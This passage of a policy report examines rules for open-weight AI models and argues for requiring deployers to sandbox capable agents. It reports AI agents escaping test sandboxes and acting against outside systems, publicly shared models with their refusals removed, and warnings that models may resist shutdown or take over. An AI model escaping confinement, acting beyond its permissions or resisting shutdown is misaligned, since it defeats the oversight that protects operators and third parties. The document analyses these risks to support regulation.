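The drafters may not have intended it, but a model exempt from Commitment 6 is also exempt from the Code's only provision on sandboxes. That provision, in an appendix to the commitment, calls for "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation", to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. Yet a weaker model can still break out of a test and damage other people's systems. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export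 ban* that Kimi K3, which is worse than GLM-5.3 at cyber tasks, got out of one of AISI's testing environments, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites.

The Code's sandbox provision also expires. Commitment 6 applies only until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so the duty to isolate an open-weight model ends when the public can start running it.

A different clause lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Public weights alone don't qualify a model, so a signatory couldn't excuse its own model just by pointing to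 GLM-5.3. This partly prevents the least cautious company from lowering the standard for everyone else.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish violations. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a longer transition period, but this doesn't apply to K3 or GLM-5.3.

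The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One concerned the security of advanced models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though the Commission hasn't named them.

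In early November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her staff were still analysing the answers to the first requests. She described such requests as the usual first step and said formal investigations were possible.

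Staffing may limit enforcement of the EU AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The European Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. This power is strong against closed models, but it works well against open ones only before publication, because an order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. To act in time, the Commission would need to know about a dangerous release in advance, and a developer that never signed the Code has little reason to volunteer its test results early.

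### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It applies to open releases because its definition of deploying a model includes letting others modify or copy it. By the time of release, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

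The law requires disclosure but sets no minimum standard. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights. As under the EU Code, the legal requirement to protect weights no longer applies once they are public. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also does not cover the models that have caused the most concern. Its training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 is estimated to have reached it. If those estimates are right, Z.ai and Moonshot could publish models that write working exploits without having to report to California.

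Under SB 813 as introduced in 2025, private bodies licensed by the state would have certified AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Certification was optional, so this version imposed no duty on developers. A certifier could have asked for a tested sandbox configuration, but people who only downloaded the weights would not have had to use it.

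New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been much closer to a real condition on publishing weights. The final version dropped the ban and follows SB 53 closely. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It will probably fail to cover the same Chinese models.

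### The White House accord and the United Kingdom

The main recent federal step is a voluntary accord on advanced AI, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could in principle examine how a signatory isolates its agents during tests, when the July incidents happened. But no court can enforce the accord, and no Chinese developer signed it.

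No law in the United Kingdom requires a developer to wait for results from AISI, one of the most experienced testers of AI models, before releasing a model. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill could make an assessment like the one of Kimi K3 a condition of release.

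### China's draft export controls

China's draft is the only proposal here that would directly control the transfer of some model weights. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others.

Ding and Anderson say the outright ban would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The clearest case would be software built to write malware or find exploitable flaws in such systems. A general model is harder to classify because the same weights can write exploits and fix bugs in ordinary software. Publishing the weights of GLM-5.3's successor could be illegal if officials treated it as an attack tool, but the ban wouldn't affect it if they looked only at purpose-built tools.

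The licensing rules explicitly name weights. ChinaTalk says they would apply to any model that meets one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 training operations, at least two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, in which the model must also have been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security or social stability if leaked. Under the narrower rule, an ordinary coding model that meets a threshold might not need a licence.

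The draft wouldn't affect weights that are already public, so it wouldn't cover K3 or GLM-5.3. For new open models, the government promises simpler procedures such as automatic licensing. Officials would learn from automatic licences which models were leaving the country, but the licences would do little to stop those exports and wouldn't require recipients to sandbox the models.

Under China's proposed AI export controls, running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though licences could be automatic where the Chinese company owns the servers. Access through an API or an app would stay outside the controls, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A successor to K3 could therefore serve American customers from China without a licence, while an American cloud company might need Moonshot to obtain one before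 running the same model.

One part is already binding and has required companies since 16 October to register any listed export before it happens. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights in early November, during this interim period. Whether or not Moonshot had to register the release, registration only notifies officials of an export, whereas a licence requirement would let them block it.

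The consultation closed on 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described the plan as a proposal two days later. They also report that Chinese developers were already becoming more careful. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model. The draft can't explain all of this caution, since Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August.

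The US export rule of January 2025 controlled certain closed weights, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported, but not open ones. The government rescinded the rule that May. A developer could have avoided it by publishing its model, whereas publication is one of the acts that might need a licence under the Chinese draft.

### What a sandboxing duty would have to define

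A law requiring people to run powerful models safely would be enforceable only if it specified which models it covers, how strong the isolation must be, who is responsible, and what counts as proof of compliance.

**The capability threshold.** Computing power is easy to count but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Neither a threshold of 10^26 operations nor China's threshold of two trillion weights would cover GLM-5.3. A top-ten ranking can change whenever another developer releases a model, so a deployer's duties could end even though its agent is as dangerous as before.

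A test of the relevant ability would be better. For example, the law could cover any model that completes more than 5% of a fixed set of exploit tasks after testers have removed its refusals. Based on the ExploitBench results, this would cover GLM-5.3 but not Kimi K3. However, K3 escaped from an AISI test, so a second test would have to measure the ability to break out of a sandbox. A public body would need to run the tests, keep some tasks secret and replace them as models learn them.

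The law should presume that fine-tuned and compressed copies are covered unless someone shows that they have lost the relevant ability. Özcan and colleagues propose tying openness to demonstrated safety and the context of use, and the same idea works here. A covered model that only answers questions can't run commands, so the duty should begin when someone connects it to a harness.

**The standard of isolation.** The law should describe results and leave the products to technical standards, which are easier to update. For a model that can exploit kernels, the minimum might be:

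- The agent doesn't share a kernel with anything its owner can't afford to lose.
- It can contact only addresses that the operator has approved.
- It never holds real passwords or keys.
- Someone outside the sandbox can stop it, and the agent can't edit the logs.

Testing a model's hacking ability should require meeting a stricter standard, because a single standard would either burden every small software firm or be too weak for a laboratory like OpenAI's.

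Whoever controls the machine that executes the agent's commands should bear the duty. If the firm with the calendar application runs its own harness, the firm is responsible, even if it rents the model from a hosting provider. If the provider sells a complete agent service and runs the commands itself, the provider is responsible. An employee who starts an agent on a work laptop acts for the employer.

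The developer should have a smaller duty that it can fulfil before it loses control of the weights. It should publish a tested sandbox configuration with them and make that configuration the default in its own instructions. Private hobbyists are the hardest case because inspecting their homes would be unreasonable. The law could exempt them from paperwork and hold them liable for damage caused by an agent they didn't isolate. No version of the duty would restrain attackers, who are already breaking the law.

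Most deployers could prove compliance by keeping three records: the model version, the sandbox settings, and the log of blocked and approved connections. A regulator would ask for them after an incident or in an occasional spot check. Setting this up would take the calendar firm perhaps a few hours, because programs like OpenShell already produce such logs.

AISI's experience with K3 suggests that documented settings don't prove a sandbox holds. A power grid operator or a laboratory that tests dangerous models should also have to hire an independent team to try to break out of the sandbox using the strongest covered model available, and repeat the test whenever a much stronger model comes out. A regulator should treat attestation from the chip only as supporting evidence until the attestation can also show that the kernel applied the restrictions.

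## Why no sandboxing requirement has been adopted

None of the laws and drafts above contains a duty like this, though one would fit on a page or two. There is little sign that any government has considered and rejected one. In the summer of 2026, officials and companies argued mostly about whether to ban Chinese open models or test models before release. The explanations below therefore rest partly on inference from those arguments.

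### Private machines are out of sight

To check for a sandbox, a regulator has to see the deployer's computer or its logs. With a downloaded model, the regulator may not know that the deployer exists. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The report used billing records from the marketplace OpenRouter, but warned that these could "drastically understate" their use because they leave out everyone who runs a private copy.

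People have removed the safety training from some of those private copies, so they no longer refuse harmful requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the term for models altered in this way.

Governments do outlaw plenty of conduct that they rarely see, as MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out with the examples of guns and copyright infringement. Whether a hidden duty changes anyone's behaviour depends on the odds of getting caught. A deployer who cares only about money will comply if

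chance of getting caught × fine > cost of complying

The difficulty of checking compliance is a good argument against requiring everybody to use a sandbox, but a poor one against requiring it of organisations that inspectors already visit. The difference between the two cases is real, though the numbers used here to illustrate it are invented. If a sandbox costs a firm $4,000 a year in staff time and a regulator finds one unconfined agent in 100 each year, the fine has to exceed $400,000 to make compliance cheaper than the risk. A fine that large would ruin many small firms. A hospital that is inspected every five years has about a one in five chance of being inspected in any given year, so for the same sandbox a fine of just over $20,000 is enough.

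### Everyone can point to someone else

Releasing a model's weights divides up the control that a closed model's developer keeps. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) traces a model from the developer to a download site, then perhaps to a team that fine-tunes it, and then to a company that builds it into a product and connects it to data and tools. After an accident, the developer can say that it no longer controlled the copy, and the deployer can say that it did not know an agent could do such a thing.

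Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, would assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. The developer would be responsible for testing and release, the download site for provenance and file checks, the product builder for permissions and deployment, and the user for deliberate misuse. Sandboxing would therefore fall to the product builder. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need a licence, and a bar can lose its licence for serving drunk customers.

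That settles who is responsible but doesn't give them the expertise they need. Some companies already have it. According to the congressional report, the delivery company DoorDash says it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the hashes of model files and allows only secure file formats. Uren finds this reassuring, and it is in DoorDash's case, but a dental practice that installs an appointment agent probably has nobody who could do the same. A duty on small deployers would therefore work only if somebody else supplied a preconfigured sandbox. The division of responsibility helps to explain why isolation didn't spread by itself, but it isn't much of an argument against a rule, since a rule could specify who is responsible.

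### Competitors who skip the precautions

Isolation adds little direct cost, about 3% for an agent running on Kimi K3 by the rough estimate above. According to the congressional report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A 3% surcharge on the Chinese model would reduce that ratio from 30 to about 29, so hardly any customers would switch back to American models because of it. The loss of usefulness probably matters more. An agent that must wait for approval before contacting a new website will finish later than a competitor's agent that doesn't, and managers will notice the delay much sooner than they notice a prevented accident.

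Developers face a similar problem when they decide how carefully to release a model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) gives the example of gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for more safety tests. OpenAI trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Such releases seem to have been normal. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6% (about 31 models) had published safety results, although many of the others may have been too weak to matter.

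DeepSeek has since become more cautious, at least on paper. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported on 4 December that the company had published a risk framework for future releases. Inc. Russia describes its three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each type of risk:

| Level | The model's ability in a risky area | Condition for publishing the weights |
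|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open models, below the leading closed ones | Extra risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin, or else a delay, a different version or reduced abilities |

The levels depend on other companies' models, so an L2 model falls to L1 as soon as a competitor publishes a better one. DeepSeek also judges the safety margin itself. None of the reported conditions concerns how users run the weights after release.

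Competition between developers explains why none attaches a sandbox condition to its licence. Competition is a weaker objection to a law requiring deployers to use sandboxes, because a firm would need the same sandbox whichever model it chose, so no developer could win customers by leaving the condition out. Deployers could still lose some business to competitors in countries without such a law.

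### Much of the open frontier is Chinese

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring a framework for testing new models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the resulting voluntary framework covers only closed models and explicitly doesn't restrict open models after their release. During a 30-day government review, a company would keep the closed model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and maintain detailed logs. This form of isolation would last only until the model's release.

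Officials told industry executives in early August that they were considering extending the voluntary framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Such a framework would still depend on Chinese companies' cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy argues in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it could never have dealt with Chinese open models.

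A compulsory American rule on publication would have a similar weakness, because Moonshot could go on publishing in China. Nobody could switch K3 off for all its users, as Anthropic did with two closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide.

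China might cooperate more than this suggests. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for openness in AI and also for security and control, and concludes that as of August Beijing hadn't decided how to balance the two. Since then, Beijing has drafted its export controls, and a Chinese standards committee has warned that the most powerful models may bypass safeguards and resist being switched off. MacCarthy would encourage cooperation by requiring every model, open or closed, to meet American safety rules to gain access to the US market.

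A rule about where agents run would need much less cooperation from other countries, because a hospital in Ohio has to obey American law whether its model comes from Beijing or San Francisco.

### How much danger do open models add?

Governments also disagree about whether open models add much to what attackers already have. The EU withdraws its exemption for open models that pose a systemic risk, China has drafted export licences for some open models, and the American review left open models out. Lambert thinks an open-weight Mythos would have been "more or less fine", and others share his doubts. The programmer who writes as antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious incident to happen inside a closed laboratory, while staff are testing a new model.

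The incidents of 2026 give him some support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on closed models, as did the AISI agents that took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in July. Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped from an AISI test environment, but it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. MacCarthy adds a case from Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. However, Ding and Anderson report that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that some criminals use open models, but not how much less they would have achieved without them.

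This dispute has little bearing on the case for isolation. It matters for deliberate misuse, where an attacker might have had another tool, but if a careless agent wipes a hospital's appointment system, it makes no difference what tools criminals already had. The incidents at closed laboratories are among the best evidence that capable agents need confinement. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives isolating whatever executes code as one lesson of the OpenAI case.

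### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The argument intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Trump administration considered putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist and issuing an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. On 24 July, a coalition led by NVIDIA and Microsoft responded with an open letter, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter had 77 signatories within days and more than 270 by 3 August.

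Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task. Customers keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. Competition also spreads the gains from AI more widely.

Their security argument is more contentious. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, and oppose prohibition. They don't mention sandboxes or isolation.

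Anthropic didn't sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He added that the tests would work only if China took part.

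Amodei's main disagreement with the letter was about who gains from wide access. He thinks attackers are at least as likely to benefit as defenders. In his example, from biology, a very capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years. The letter was written with cyberattacks in mind, where a defender can sometimes ship a fix within days, so both could be right about their own examples. But the letter is too optimistic even about cyberattacks, because maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November.

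Both sides also have money at stake. NVIDIA sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and Microsoft hosts open models alongside closed ones, as The State of AI points out. Docker and Modal, which provide sandboxes, also signed and would presumably benefit from a sandboxing requirement. Anthropic sells closed models at premium prices. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei denies that protecting his business was ever the goal.

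Commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, but both signed the letter over the weekend after it appeared, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

### What Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2

The best practical example of openness helping defenders comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, explains that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. The providers of leading closed models blocked the material because it was full of real attack commands and their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

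Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, and the work took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis sent none of the attacker's data or the exposed credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before they need one.

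Willison thinks that limits on closed models may be making everyone less safe. But a closed provider could let verified investigators bypass its filters. Diana Kelley of Noma Security says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered this. Such access would keep investigators' requests from being blocked, but they would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

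Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It is not an argument against sandboxes either, because GLM-5.2 was reading logs on the company's own hardware and could presumably have done that without an internet connection.

### Greenblatt's case for tolerating a deadly release

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has considered a much harder case, a model that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He nevertheless thinks that the benefits would probably be greater. His argument has four main premises:

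1. Publication would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Without publication, closed models would have good safeguards against such misuse.
2. The later risks from far more powerful AI are enormous. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity.
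3. Open weights reduce those later risks, because outside researchers can retrain and examine the models, and because the public learns sooner what AI can do.
4. Companies and governments won't handle the later risks well by themselves. If they did, or if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, open weights would be worth much less.

The first premise is very uncertain, as Greenblatt says. An extra 0.1 percentage points multiplied by 30 million deaths gives 30,000 a year, so the rest of his 100,000 has to come from a somewhat larger increase, worse pandemics or copycat attacks. One commenter, Vasco Grilo, compared the estimate with the historical average for epidemics, equivalent to about 2.4 million deaths a year at today's population. Greenblatt's figure would raise that by about 4%. Grilo couldn't say whether this was too high or too low.

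But the estimate of pandemic deaths hardly affects the conclusion. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people. To save 100,000 of them, a year of open releases would have to reduce the later risk by only about 0.006% of its size. Even with a million deaths a year, the reduction needed to break even would be about 0.06%.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, and nobody can measure an effect that small. Open weights could easily raise the risk of a takeover instead. Greenblatt accepts that open models may help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad. If open weights raised the risk by 0.006% on net, publication would cause about 200,000 deaths a year instead of breaking even. Readers who consider a takeover far less likely can also reject the second premise. If the risk were 300 times smaller, open weights would have to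 reduce it by almost 2%, which is a lot to expect from a year of outside research.

Greenblatt doesn't recommend publication. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and says a company would be acting aggressively if it imposed this harm without a decision from an impartial and legitimate body. He advises people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against such releases, partly because the fight would use a lot of political influence. He would probably oppose open weights once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and adapt without human help. Until then, he wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to push for better screening of DNA orders.

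A sandboxing requirement would do little to change the benefits or harms of open-weight models. Researchers can still retrain and examine a model inside a sandbox, and someone who wants help with a virus needs only the text a model produces.

### Opposing a ban isn't opposing a sandbox

The arguments against banning open weights are fairly strong, but most of them don't apply to requiring isolation. A company that runs K3 in a microVM still pays the low price, keeps its data in-house and can change supplier. The free-speech argument doesn't apply either. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway. That concern is about permission to publish, and a rule about which parts of a hospital's network an agent can reach doesn't stop anyone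 from publishing.

MacCarthy makes a similar point about safety testing. He agrees with the letter's signatories that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says this doesn't mean open models should be exempt from the duties that apply to closed ones. Buytaert, who places himself "firmly in the open-weights camp", would let a government block a release only if it were clear that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He applies this test only to blocking. For ordinary regulation, he wants duties at each point of control, and he lists isolation among the measures that determine whether harm can still be prevented.

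A few objections to a ban also apply to a sandboxing requirement. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, so a badly written requirement could favour the biggest companies, much as critics say a ban would. It could also make open models less attractive if it applied only to them, but this is easy to avoid by covering any agent above a certain capability, whether its weights are open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends the same general approach, with rules based on capability and enforceable controls rather than openness.

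### Two narrower rules

A government could start with the deployers it can already reach. One rule might cover hosting providers that sell complete agent services and run the agents' commands themselves. Another might cover operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids.

| Obstacle | Rule for hosting providers | Rule for critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Private machines are out of sight | Avoided, because the provider runs the commands on its own machines | Mostly avoided where a regulator already inspects the operator |
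| Responsibility is split | Avoided, because the provider controls the sandbox | Avoided, because the operator controls the network |
| Competitors skip the precautions | Partly avoided, since customers can move to a provider abroad | Mostly avoided, since a power grid can't move abroad |
| The models come from China | Avoided for providers inside the country | Avoided |
| Governments disagree about added risk | Mostly avoided, because the rule targets accidents | Mostly avoided, for the same reason |

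The infrastructure rule would be easier to adopt because operators are few and known to the authorities, an accident could hurt many people, and a sandbox costs very little compared with running a power grid. Some hospitals would need outside help to set one up.

The rule for hosting providers would reach more deployers, including small firms with no security staff, because the service would include a working sandbox. It would miss customers who buy only the model's text output and run the commands on their own computers. A provider could also avoid the duty by no longer offering to run commands, which would leave its customers to run them on their own computers. To prevent this, the law could also require providers that sell only text to supply a tested sandbox for customers to use on their own computers. The American idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models could be adapted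 to serve the same purpose by making them liable for running any highly capable agent without isolation, wherever its developer is based.

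## How soon a new open model runs without a sandbox

Either rule would have to be in force before a model's release to help from the start, because people begin using a new open model almost immediately. Four later events follow within hours to months. The first agent to run without isolation can already damage its owner's files. The first public copy with refusals removed saves attackers from having to make one. Wide business use increases the number of agents that can go wrong. An independent assessment helps deployers decide how strong a sandbox they need, so it is most useful if it arrives before the other three.

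### Three release timelines

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights in two weeks. In the meantime, the model was available through Z.ai's API, its coding subscription and its ZCode tool, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Outsiders had access by 18 August, when the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rated it level with Kimi K3 in general ability. By 28 August, the Russian technology site The Geek had reported that the weights were out.

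Nine days later, on 6 September, the model's page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads, 37 compressed copies and three fine-tuned ones. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, according to Fasano and colleagues, whose study for Anthropic came out on 29 September. Irregular's results followed a month later. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

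Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It also released tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. K3.1 Pro was also hosted first, through Moonshot's API from 23 October, and Mint reported that the company had promised the weights for 4 November. Metro Libre says Moonshot released them that day, while IT之家 gives 5 November, probably because Beijing is several hours ahead.

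| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 28 August | 27 July | 4 November |
| Hosted model available | 10 to 14 days earlier | 11 days earlier | 12 days earlier |
| First fine-tuned copies | Within 9 days | Date unknown | Date unknown |
| First government cyber assessment | 20 days later | 4 days earlier | Date unknown |

### The first agent without isolation

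Nobody has to report starting an agent, so the date of a model's first unsandboxed run has to be inferred. It probably falls before the developer publishes the weights, because a programmer who already uses a coding harness can often switch to a new hosted model by changing a setting. The harness then runs commands where it did before, with or without a sandbox. Z.ai's early restrictions on GLM-5.3 covered its most sensitive cyber functions but not where a customer's harness ran ordinary commands.

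The risk of accidents therefore begins with hosted access. Publishing the weights adds private copies, which have no provider to notice trouble and close an account. These copies can also start quickly, as when Hyperstack had K3 running on rented chips the day after its release. A user would still have to connect a harness, but ready-made ones are easy to install.

Many people who download such a model will want to use it as an agent, because recent models have improved at agentic work. The Geek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 4.6 for GLM-5.2. IT之家 reports a similar improvement in how reliably K3.1 Pro runs commands, according to a ranking based on more than 17,500 real agent sessions.

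According to the model card's benchmark notes, Z.ai ran each task in an isolated container in two of its tests of GLM-5.3. In three cyber tests, it let the agent contact only a short list of essential websites, which it says was to prevent cheating. The card's section on running the model locally covers serving software and settings for how long the model reasons, but not isolation. A user who follows that section will get a working model and no sandbox unless their harness provides one.

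AutoGPT, from 2023, is an early example of how quickly people try reckless things with agents. Pirch and colleagues name it as one of the first widely discussed agents, and someone soon gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. ChaosGPT did little more than search the web and post on Twitter. Both relied on models far weaker than GLM-5.3, so the episode is only of historical interest.

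### The chance that everyone uses a sandbox

Simple arithmetic also suggests that the first unsandboxed run comes early. Suppose *N* people or organisations deploy a model, and each leaves out the sandbox with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. Each one uses a sandbox with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 1% and *N* = 1,000, the chance that every deployer uses a sandbox is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. At least one deployer will almost certainly run the model without a sandbox, and on average ten will. At the same *p*, the chance that at least one deployer omits the sandbox passes 50% with only 69 deployers.

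| Chance that one deployer omits the sandbox | 100 deployers | 1,000 deployers | 10,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The table shows the probability that every deployer uses a sandbox. Even if each deployer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of not using one, it is very unlikely that all deployers will use one once a model has 10,000 of them.

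GLM-5.3's download figures allow a rough estimate. Downloads outnumber deployments, because one deployer can download a model many times and many people who download it never run it. If only one download in 1,000 led to a separate deployment, which is a cautious assumption, there would still be about 410 deployments in nine days, or 45 a day. If 1% of those had no sandbox, the first would appear after about two days on average. If 10% had none, it would appear after about five hours. Nobody has measured the actual share for GLM-5.3, but 1% seems optimistic because the user usually has to set up the sandbox.

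### Where independence fails

Many deployers copy the same instructions, so their choices aren't independent. Suppose all 1,000 use the same start-up command, and there is a 1% chance that whoever wrote it left out the sandbox. The chance that everyone is sandboxed is then 99%, compared with 0.004% if each deployer independently had a 1% chance of leaving it out.

The average number of unsandboxed deployments is still ten. If people choose independently, the actual number would usually be close to ten, but if they all use the same command, it would usually be zero and occasionally 1,000. A flaw in a popular sandbox would likewise expose all its users at once.

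Real deployers are somewhere between these extremes. Engineers at one company may all use the same configuration from their IT department, while hobbyists choose among several guides. Some people don't intend to confine their agents at all, and even one such person makes universal sandboxing impossible. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An attacker might well use a sandbox to protect their own machine, but the sandbox would have to let the agent reach the target.

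The formula implies only that a safety plan that depends on everyone using a sandbox will fail, probably within days of the model's release. Sandboxes are still useful, just as seat belts are useful even if one driver doesn't wear one.

### Why the share and the access matter more

The first unsandboxed agent may do no harm. It might only fix a calendar on a spare laptop. The total damage depends on how many agents run without isolation, how often they do something harmful, and what they can reach when they do.

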